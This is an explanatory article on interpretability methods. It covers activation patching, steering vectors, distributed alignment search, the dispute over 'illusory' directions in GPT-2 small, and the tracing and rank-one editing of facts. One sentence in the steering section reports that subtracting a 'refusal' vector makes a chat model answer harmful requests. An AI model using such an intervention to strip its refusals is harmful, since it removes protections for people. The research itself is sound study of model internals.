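# When optimized interventions on a model's activations succeed where natural activations do not

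## Interventions on activations and what their success could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher pauses a network partway through a run, replaces some of the numbers it has computed, lets the run continue, and compares the result with the network's usual output. If the change turns "Rome" into "Paris", the researcher might conclude that those numbers encode the name of the city. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists editing stored knowledge and steering behavior among the safety uses of this work, so it matters whether these conclusions are sound.

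Conclusions drawn from interventions on a network's activations are least secure when the researcher found the intervention by optimization, using an algorithm to adjust the activations until they had the desired effect. Optimized activations sometimes have effects that none of the network's natural activations have. This may reveal an ability the network already had, or it may depend on parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't activate. It may also mislead researchers about how the network computes.

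### How a transformer computes

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in" can hold information about the tower. The MLP layer processes each position separately. Both layers take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical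 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this sum. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and position for a given input. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, a residual stream activation has 768 numbers. An activation is natural if the unmodified model produces it on an actual input.

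In GPT-2 small, the MLP layer expands its 768 input numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then multiplies by an output matrix, W_out, that brings them back down to 768. Because W_out maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, form its null space, which is the set of directions it maps to zero. A change of any size along one of these directions has no effect on what the rest of the model receives from that layer.

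Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. One could rotate it, and all the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason for a concept to sit in a single coordinate, and researchers usually look for directions or subspaces instead.

### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

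A whole activation holds many things at once, so a researcher may want to patch a single direction. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let the dot product v·act measure how far an activation extends along v. Patching from input A into input B along v gives

act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

The formula replaces B's component along v with A's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. For example, if activations have two numbers, with act_A = (6, 1), act_B = (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·act_A is 4.4 and v·act_B is 1.4. The difference is 3, so the patched activation is (1, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 3.4). The second number was 1 in both runs and is now 3.4. With v = (1, 0), the same formula would have given (6, 1), which is A's activation. If the second number is 1 on every input the model receives, the patch along (0.6, 0.8) has combined two ordinary activations into one that is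 nothing like either. If v lies in the null space of W_out, the patch has no effect, because W_out sends the added term to zero.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, usually at every position, multiplied by a strength that the researcher chooses. A common way to get a steering vector is to average the activations on prompts that show some property and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses two such vectors. Subtracting one of them, a "refusal" vector, from a chat model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. A researcher can also train a vector, starting from arbitrary numbers and adjusting them by gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that most improves the result) until the model behaves as wanted. Unlike a difference of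 averages, a trained vector is not tied to how natural activations vary unless the researcher builds in that constraint.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses training, but for a more ambitious purpose: to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a small example that one can check by hand. Their network computes logical AND. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden numbers:

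h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and it always answers correctly.

One hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. We can test it by patching h₁ from a source input (1, 1) into a base input (0, 1). In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing the stored first input from 0 to 1, so the answer should become "true". In the network, h₁ from the source (0.60) and h₂ from the base (0.94) sum to 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The hypothesis fails only because it uses the wrong axes. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. Patching the first of these from the source and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

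Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches what the hypothesized algorithm predicts. The AND network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. For the first variable, patching along the original axes gives the predicted output for 15 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 94%, and patching along the rotated axes gives it for all 16.

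In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS finds one by gradient descent. It runs patches in the rotated coordinates, compares the outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues applied this to a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. DAS reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that works out the two equalities and then compares them. An exhaustive search over groups of neurons, without rotation, reached at most 60%. So optimization can uncover structure that a search restricted to the given axes misses. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful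 account of the network under the interventions performed. But IIA compares only outputs, so it can't distinguish between different routes to the same output.

### Three senses of "natural activations never would"

The claim that an intervention does what natural activations never would can mean three things. An activation is *unreachable* if no input produces exactly that vector. It is *remote* if it lies far from every vector that inputs produce. Its effect is *unmatched* if no natural activation or prompt that anyone has tried reproduces it.

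An activation set by an intervention can be unreachable (no prompt produces it), remote (far from every value that prompts produce) or unmatched (it has an effect that no prompt produces). A toy model shows how these properties differ. Suppose a model has 101 possible prompts and its activation is a single number. The prompts give 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the model outputs "yes" whenever the number exceeds 0.5. An activation of 0.705 is unreachable because no prompt gives that value. It is not remote, because the nearest natural value is only 0.005 away, and it is not unmatched, because fifty prompts also produce "yes". An activation of 40 is remote, but the output is still "yes". Now suppose the model also has a unit that changes the output to "maybe" only between 0.702 and 0.708. An activation of 0.705 is then unmatched despite being close to natural values, because no prompt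 can elicit "maybe".

In real language models, almost all possible activations are unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces them, because prompts form a countable set while activations lie in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a steered activation is almost surely unreachable. They leave for future work how close steered activations come to those that prompts produce, so their theorem is very little help in determining whether the rest of the model processes steered activations differently from natural ones.

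How far an activation is from natural ones depends on how distance is measured, and the distance may not matter. For example, a very large change within the null space of W_out moves an MLP activation far from natural ones but doesn't change the output. Whether an effect is unmatched by natural activations depends on how hard people have searched, and a better prompt found later can overturn the finding.

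### What a success could mean

If an optimized intervention has an effect that natural activations do not match, one possibility is that the model has a latent capability, meaning the trained weights already support the skill but ordinary prompts do not bring it out. In that case, a better prompt, some worked examples, or a little further training should also bring it out. The intervention should also work on problems not used to find it, since a single fixed vector cannot store the answers to thousands of unseen questions.

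The intervention may instead work through a hidden pathway, which is downstream computation that natural inputs do not trigger. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) make this precise by comparing the patched run with natural runs that end in the same output and asking whether the decision depends on computation that the natural runs lack. If this explanation is right, holding the later units within the ranges they show in natural runs should shrink or remove the effect, and disabling the pathway should leave the model's ordinary behavior unchanged.

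When someone patches a direction in a layer and the output changes as predicted, they may conclude that the model ordinarily uses that direction for the task. If the conclusion is wrong, the fault is in the researcher's claim, and the network itself may be doing nothing odd. A wrong conclusion should fail other tests, such as patching the whole layer or removing it. People disagree about how often to call such conclusions false. Makelov and colleagues call certain successes of DAS illusions. Wu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on DAS, reply that well-supported examples would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". Making the claim explicit resolves part of this dispute. A successful patch shows that a direction *can* control the output, but further evidence is needed to show that the model normally *does* use it.

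Finally, the intervention may supply the computation itself. In the extreme case, a researcher could work out the answer separately and insert a vector for it just before the output, which would succeed on almost any network. One sign of this problem is that the method also works on networks that lack the skill. Geiger and colleagues ran a check of this kind by applying DAS to networks with random weights that performed at chance on the equality task. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA at all, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a sign that DAS cannot build wholly new behaviors out of random structure. The result for small networks supports that interpretation, but the result for large ones means that a high score can partly reflect the size of the hidden layer DAS had to search.

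These readings can all be true of one experiment. A trained vector might bring out a real skill (a latent capability) through states that no prompt produces (a hidden pathway), while the researcher wrongly concludes that the model normally keeps the skill switched off along that same direction (a false account). How much the hidden pathway matters depends on the claim being made. Divergence from natural activations is called harmless if it leaves that claim intact and pernicious if it makes the claim false.

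### Why optimization sharpens the problem

Any intervention can push a network into an unusual state. Optimization makes this problem worse because the training objective measures only whether the intervention produces the wanted output, not how. If a natural mechanism and a hidden pathway both lead to that output, gradient descent will favor whichever raises the score faster, or mix the two.

An optimizer searching for an intervention has many directions to choose from. In the 3,072 dimensions of a GPT-2 small MLP layer, a direction can combine a part that differs between two inputs but doesn't affect the output, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, with a part that affects the output but hardly differs between the inputs, which they call dormant. Picking directions at random would rarely produce a useful combination, but an optimizer that targets the output can find one routinely.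 Testing on new examples catches directions that work only on the sentences they were trained on, but a direction that combines disconnected and dormant parts may work just as well on new sentences.

Liu and Chen measured this pull by adding hidden pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every prompt in their benchmark. They then trained DAS on the altered models. In one task, the model had to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun. Among pathways whose activity was visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task drew more than half of their decision margin from the added pathways, even though the natural mechanism was still present. Liu and Chen deliberately made the pathways strong, so these percentages describe what happens when a strong shortcut exists, not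 how often ordinary training creates one.

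## A direction in GPT-2 that seems to carry the order of two names

Makelov and colleagues first showed how a patch can combine a disconnected part with a dormant part in a network small enough to work through by hand. They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. Their paper appeared in November 2023. Two months later, the group behind DAS published a reply disputing both the word "illusion" and the evidence. Researchers were still working on the disagreement in late 2026.

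### A network with three hidden units

The small network takes one number, x, and multiplies it by the weights w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state (x, 0, x). It then computes its output using the weights w₂ = (0, 2, 1), which gives 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input.

Unit 3 copies the input to the output. Unit 1 also holds the input, but its output weight is 0, so changing its value cannot affect the output. Unit 2 has an output weight of 2 and could affect the output, but its value is 0 for every input.

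Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1. The two hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as if the input had been 5. Patching unit 1 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching unit 2 replaces 0 with 0, so it changes nothing.

Now suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. The hidden states have components 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v. Multiplying the difference, 4/√2, by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives the patched state (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

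So patching a mixture of the two units has the same effect as patching unit 3, even though patching either one alone does nothing. Unit 3 itself keeps its old value of 1. For any pair of inputs, patching the mixture from x′ into x gives the state ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output x′. A researcher who looked only at outputs would give the mixture and unit 3 the same perfect score.

### Why the mixture works

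Makelov and colleagues call a subspace causally disconnected if changing its value never changes the output. They call a subspace dormant if swapping in values from other natural inputs almost never changes the output much, but some other value would. Dormancy therefore depends on the choice of inputs. A direction that barely varies across sentences about two people in a shop might vary a lot across computer code.

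For a patch to work, the two inputs must differ along the patched direction, and the rest of the network must respond to changes along it. A mixture can get the difference from a disconnected direction and the response from a dormant one. Let d and m be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with d disconnected and m dormant, and let

v = d cos α + m sin α

Suppose the two inputs differ by an amount D along the disconnected direction d and do not differ along the dormant direction m. Then they differ by D cos α along v, and the patch adds D cos α times v to the activation. The component of this along m is D cos α sin α, which is zero if v consists only of d or only of m. The patch is most effective at α = 45°, where v has equal parts of each and the component along m reaches its maximum of D/2.

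In the small network, D is 4, so unit 2 moves by 2, and its output weight turns this into 4. With a weight of 1, the patched output would have been 3, and with a weight of 3, it would have been 7. The perfect match with unit 3 comes from the choice of weights.

Makelov and colleagues expect such combinations in most MLP layers of a transformer. Suppose an early component writes some fact about the input to the residual stream and a later component reads it, while an MLP layer in between plays no role. The MLP layer still receives the residual stream, so its activations vary with the fact. Some of that variation falls in the large null space of W_out, which provides the disconnected direction. Given the right activation, W_out can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one the later component reads. This provides the dormant direction.

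To check whether the nonlinear function inside the MLP layer scrambles the fact before it reaches the null space, the researchers compared the geometry of GPT-2 small's activations before the function with their geometry in the null space after it, using 250,000 samples per layer. A linear fit explained roughly 80% or more of the variance in every layer except the first. If this argument is right, whether such a direction exists depends on where an MLP layer sits and hardly at all on what the layer has learned.

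### The name-order task

The test in GPT-2 small used sentences that introduce two people, repeat one of their names and stop where the other name belongs. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should fill in "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does it, so Makelov and colleagues had an independent account to compare with.

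Each attention layer contains several heads, which independently move information between positions. In Wang's account, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (of 12, counting from 0) determine whether the repeated name came first or second and write this to the residual stream at the last token. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and makes no significant contribution.

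Because the signal is mostly about position, transplanting it should cause a predictable mistake. Take these two prompts:

- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right answer is "Mary" in both prompts. In the second prompt the repeated name comes first, so the signal steers attention away from the first name. If we patch that signal into the first prompt, it steers attention away from Mary, the first name there, and the model should answer "John".

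Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the 3,072 activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. Their data combined 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places in three sentence templates. They tested on names, objects, places and a template that they had kept out of training.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. It averages about 3.5 without a patch, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one. They report the percentage by which a patch reduces this difference. At 100% the two names are equally likely, above 100% the wrong name is more likely, and a negative figure means the patch increased the difference in favor of the correct name. They also report interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the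 model predicts the repeated name.

| Patch at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
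| Its part that name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its part that they cannot read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

### The direction in the MLP layer

For a prompt that starts with a logit difference of 3.5, a fall of 46.7% leaves 1.87. The odds in favor of the correct name drop from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, a large effect for one direction in one component. But replacing the whole MLP activation, including the part along that direction, slightly raises the model's confidence in the correct name.

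To find out why, Makelov and colleagues split the trained direction into two parts, one in the null space of W_out and one in its row space, the set of directions perpendicular to the null space. Any effect on the rest of the model has to go through the row-space part. When they removed the null-space part, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. It should have stayed about the same if the null-space part didn't contribute.

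The null-space part has a length of about 0.65 and the row-space part about 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts. If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, a rough estimate from these lengths is that about five sixths of the difference the patch picks up between the two prompts comes from the null space, which W_out normally discards. This is consistent with plots of the activations, where the two name orders are much further apart along the null-space part than along the row-space part.

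The researchers also measured the MLP layer's output to the residual stream along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This output hardly depends on name order without the patch, but depends on it strongly, and with the opposite sign, when the patch is applied.

Perhaps the layer stores name order in a larger subspace, and one direction captures only part of it. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 62%. They then split all 100 directions into their null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200 parts together. Although this replaced more of the activation, it reduced the logit difference by only 17%. In the residual stream, the same split made almost no difference (190% before and 200% after). The small network behaves the same way as the MLP layer. If we patch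 units 1 and 2 together, the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, because each unit receives a value that it has on a real input. Patching the mixture works only because it ties the units together, so that variation in unit 1 changes unit 2.

Their most persuasive experiment used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real layer's. They trained a direction in the random MLP's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the MLP's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction from the real layer had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in a layer cannot be evidence that the layer has learned something about them.

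### Why the researchers trust the residual-stream direction

Makelov and colleagues judged the direction that DAS found in the residual stream to be a largely faithful account of how the model represents name order. They tested it in much the same way.

The residual stream after layer 8 has no null space like that of W_out, because the later components together read every direction. The researchers instead kept only the part of the trained direction that lies within the 192 of 768 dimensions that the three main name mover heads read to determine where they attend. This reduced the direction's effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, a small loss compared with the one in the MLP layer. The part they kept has 91% of the direction's length, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

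They also computed a direction without training on the model's answers. For each prompt, they found the small change in the residual stream that would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other, then averaged these changes. The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained one, where 1 means identical and random directions would give about 0.03. Patching along it reduces the logit difference by 111.5%.

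Makelov and colleagues then looked for the components that write to the trained direction. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal wrote different amounts for the two name orders. The MLP layer did so only under the trained MLP patch. The location also helps, because everything computed earlier at the last token passes through the residual stream there, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS at such bottlenecks and checking its results with evidence other than the model's output.

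Several kinds of evidence that could have conflicted all support the residual-stream direction. Much of that evidence was available only because others had already traced the circuit by hand. Researchers who use DAS on a new task usually have no such analysis to compare their results with.

### The reply from the DAS group

Wu and colleagues accept most of the mathematics and agree that directions of this kind will be common in MLP layers between communicating components. They mainly object to the word "illusion". The activations that a network produces on real inputs vary in many directions, and this variation need not avoid the null space of the next linear map. A faithful representation can therefore have a null-space part too, and they don't consider this geometric property a defect that makes a direction illusory.

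They are right that a null-space part proves nothing by itself. But Makelov and colleagues based their judgment on what happened when they removed that part and on the failure of the whole-layer patch. Activations ordinarily vary in the null space without any effect. The trained patch turns that variation into a change that W_out passes on, which the unpatched model does not do on either prompt.

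The second objection is that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% is tiny compared with the model's own accuracy of about 91% on the task and the roughly 85% that Wu and colleagues had reached in earlier work on a different model. They read 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order.

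They also distrust the logit-difference measure, because a large percentage fall can correspond to a trivial change in behavior. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the behavior is practically the same. The arithmetic is correct, but the example starts from a near tie. GPT-2 small starts from an average logit difference of 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% removes about 1.6 logits.

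Low accuracy is also weak evidence that a component does nothing. In their reply, Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 attention head separately, and every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. Wu and colleagues concluded that the signal was spread across heads and became effective only when several acted together, not that those two heads were irrelevant. Makelov and colleagues had given the same reason for using logit differences. If each of three components removes almost half of the model's preference, the three together can reverse it, though none would change the answer alone.

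Both groups believe that the layer-8 MLP does not normally carry name order, but they disagree about whether DAS suggested that it does. Someone who required a high interchange accuracy would have dismissed the MLP direction at once, while someone looking for one contributor among many could easily have accepted it. The random-weights experiment matters most to someone using the looser standard, and the reply doesn't discuss it.

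Wu and colleagues also object that plots of activations show only correlations, and that an activation can track a concept closely without affecting the model's behavior. This is true, but patching the whole layer and patching the row-space part are both interventions, and they support the same conclusion as the plots. Their reply also criticizes a related experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which raises separate questions about editing.

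### Checking the row-space test

The reply by Wu and colleagues includes a calculation meant to show that the row-space test rejects good directions as well as bad ones. They applied the test to unit 3 of the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful one.

The output depends on the hidden state only through w₂ = (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line along (0, 2, 1), and the null space is everything perpendicular to it. The row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The hidden states for inputs 5 and 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a dot product of 0.8 with (0, 0.4, 0.2). The patch therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output by 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8. The patched network gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the good direction seems to lose 80% of its effect.

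The arithmetic is correct, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length about 0.45. The formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back, so the short vector shrinks the effect to a fifth of what it should be. With the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), which raises the network's output by 4, to 5.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the two parts to length 1, and write that this would make the apparent illusion larger. The calculation gives the opposite result, since rescaling removes the loss completely.

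But this doesn't fix the test in the small network, because the bad direction also passes. The row space is a single line, along (0, 2, 1), so the bad direction's row-space part at length 1 is the same vector and also gives an output of 5.

| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Unit 3, (0, 0, 1) | Mixture, (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| Row-space part at its original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
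| Row-space part at length 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction with only unit 1 removed | 5 | 1 |

The test even ranks the mixture above unit 3 when the vectors keep their original lengths, and it doesn't distinguish the two when the vectors are scaled to length 1. Only removing unit 1 by itself separates them. That removal leaves the rest of the null space in place, so it relies on treating the three units as the correct axes.

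GPT-2 small differs from the small example because the row space of its W_out has 768 dimensions. Two directions in the MLP layer can therefore have quite different row-space parts, so the test can give different answers for them. Makelov and colleagues patched along unit vectors in GPT-2, so the shrinkage that produced 1.8 does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%. The reply's calculation shows a weakness in the small example but does not undermine the GPT-2 result.

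### Rotating the hidden layer

Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the three units have no special status. One can describe the same hidden state using these perpendicular axes:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3

The network still copies its input. The first coordinate now holds x/√2, and the output multiplies it by √2 to recover x. The second coordinate varies with the input, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The third is always 0 and has an output weight of √3, so it is dormant. The "illusory" mixture now carries the input to the output, and the old unit 3 combines only the disconnected and dormant coordinates.

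Comparing the patched states with natural ones doesn't restore the distinction between the two patches. Every natural state in this network has the form (x, 0, x), and both patches move the state off that line. Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), about 2.8 from the nearest natural state. Patching the mixture, the supposedly bad patch, gives (3, 2, 1), which is slightly closer at about 2.4.

Wu and colleagues use another rotation, with axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). Along these axes the network computes x − x + x, which can be described as copying the input in two ways, with a third term cancelling one of the copies. They see this as one of several correct descriptions of the network, and the theory behind DAS allows more than one. On this view, the mixture is a real copy of the input whose effect normally cancels out.

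Makelov and colleagues considered the same interpretation for the layer-8 MLP: one subspace might promote the position signal while another suppresses it, so that the layer as a whole does almost nothing. They admit that they have no definition of a true explanation that would rule this out, and that other researchers have found whole attention heads that partly cancel each other. But they think it unlikely here. Similar directions appear even when the weights are random, and by their argument there should be one in every MLP layer between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all of those layers contained strong features that happened to cancel almost exactly.

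They also argue that real models have boundaries that the small network lacks. The rotation turns the mixture into an ordinary carrier of the signal, but doing the same for the MLP direction would require axes that combine the MLP's activations with the residual stream that passes around it. Attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different work. Heads often manipulate text in the prompt, while researchers have linked MLP layers more to recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes the two is likely to be more complicated and less useful.

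This is a reasonable preference for simple explanations, but not a proof. The evidence against the MLP direction is strong if we accept components as the units of explanation, but if we allow any change of axes across the whole model, it becomes hard to say what would make a direction illusory.

### Later work

Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS and co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author of the version published at ICLR 2024. That version keeps the term "illusion" and the same results for the name-order task. A later critique of DAS, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), lists the paper among works that found problems with the wider approach.

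*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the most detailed later treatment of why a trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. It proves that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. In the layer-8 MLP, patching one direction gives 46.7% and patching the whole activation gives −8%, so the rest of the activation must contribute about −55%.

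An example from Tanyel and Ayvaz suggests that this result need not be evidence of cancelling features. Suppose the input changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation leaves the output unchanged. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation by (½, ½) and raises the output by ½, while patching along (1, −1)/√2 moves it by (½, −½) and lowers the output by ½. The input never changed the second coordinate. Splitting the activation created both of these opposite effects, so the negative one need not come from a separate mechanism in the network.

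They also point out that the direction Makelov and colleagues judged faithful reduces the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace such excesses to the training objective. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to make the logit difference as favorable as possible, with no target value, and this kind of objective rewards a direction for going beyond what the network itself does. In the three-unit network, a direction trained to raise the output as far as possible would produce about 9.3 when patched from input 5, although input 5 itself produces only 5.

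So the residual-stream direction may be close to the one the model uses and still exaggerate its effect. A direction can also have an effect of normal size without being faithful. In the three-unit network, patching along the mixture has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden state, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not show that the mixture relies on a dormant unit.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then compared trained directions with whole-activation patches at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six language models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole patch at 16,489 of them, or about 90%. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in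 the layer-8 MLP. Most of the DAS effects at these 4,300 places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire input, though one in ten exceeded 43%.

These results qualify the advice to look in the residual stream. The residual stream is a bottleneck for everything computed earlier at the same position, but later layers can read other positions directly. A single position in the middle of a sentence therefore isn't a bottleneck for the whole model. Much of the excess came from trained directions that changed where later heads attended. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention fixed at its unpatched values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while whole-activation patches kept 90% of their total effect.

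They do not think their comparison settles whether such effects are illusions or, as Wu and colleagues argue, latent structure. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces when it receives a complete activation from a real input. They leave open whether another input could activate the same pathways without any intervention.

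## Editing a fact in a layer that does not store it

Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment, on facts instead of names, because it bears on an older puzzle about editing. Researchers can change a language model's answer about where the Space Needle is by altering one matrix in one MLP layer. Such edits work about as well in layers where tracing the model's recall finds little sign of the fact. This is puzzling because researchers originally used tracing to choose which layer to edit, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm their choice.

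### Tracing a fact to a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the tracing method and the edit. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and stores every activation. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but replaces one activation with its stored value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information that matters for the answer.

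GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

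### Changing a fact with a rank-one edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats W_out as a lookup table. The key, k, is the MLP activation at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value, W_out k, is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages k over several texts that end with the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a new value, y, that makes the model answer "Paris" when y replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

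W′ = W_out + abᵀ

Adding the rank-one matrix abᵀ to W_out adds (b·x)a to the layer's output for any activation x. If a = y − W_out k and b·k = 1, the edited layer outputs y for the key k. Many vectors b satisfy b·k = 1, and ROME picks the one whose dot products with activations from ordinary text are smallest overall, so that other facts change little.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from their CounterFact dataset. After editing, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100% of cases and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which should keep the old answer, the old answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits at the last subject token in the middle layers generalized best, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

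### How well tracing predicts editing

That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers. Separately, they edited the fact at each of nine layers and recorded how far each edit moved the probability of the new answer toward 1, which they call the rewrite score.

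If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where the tracing effect is large. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 reached an average rewrite score of 99%.

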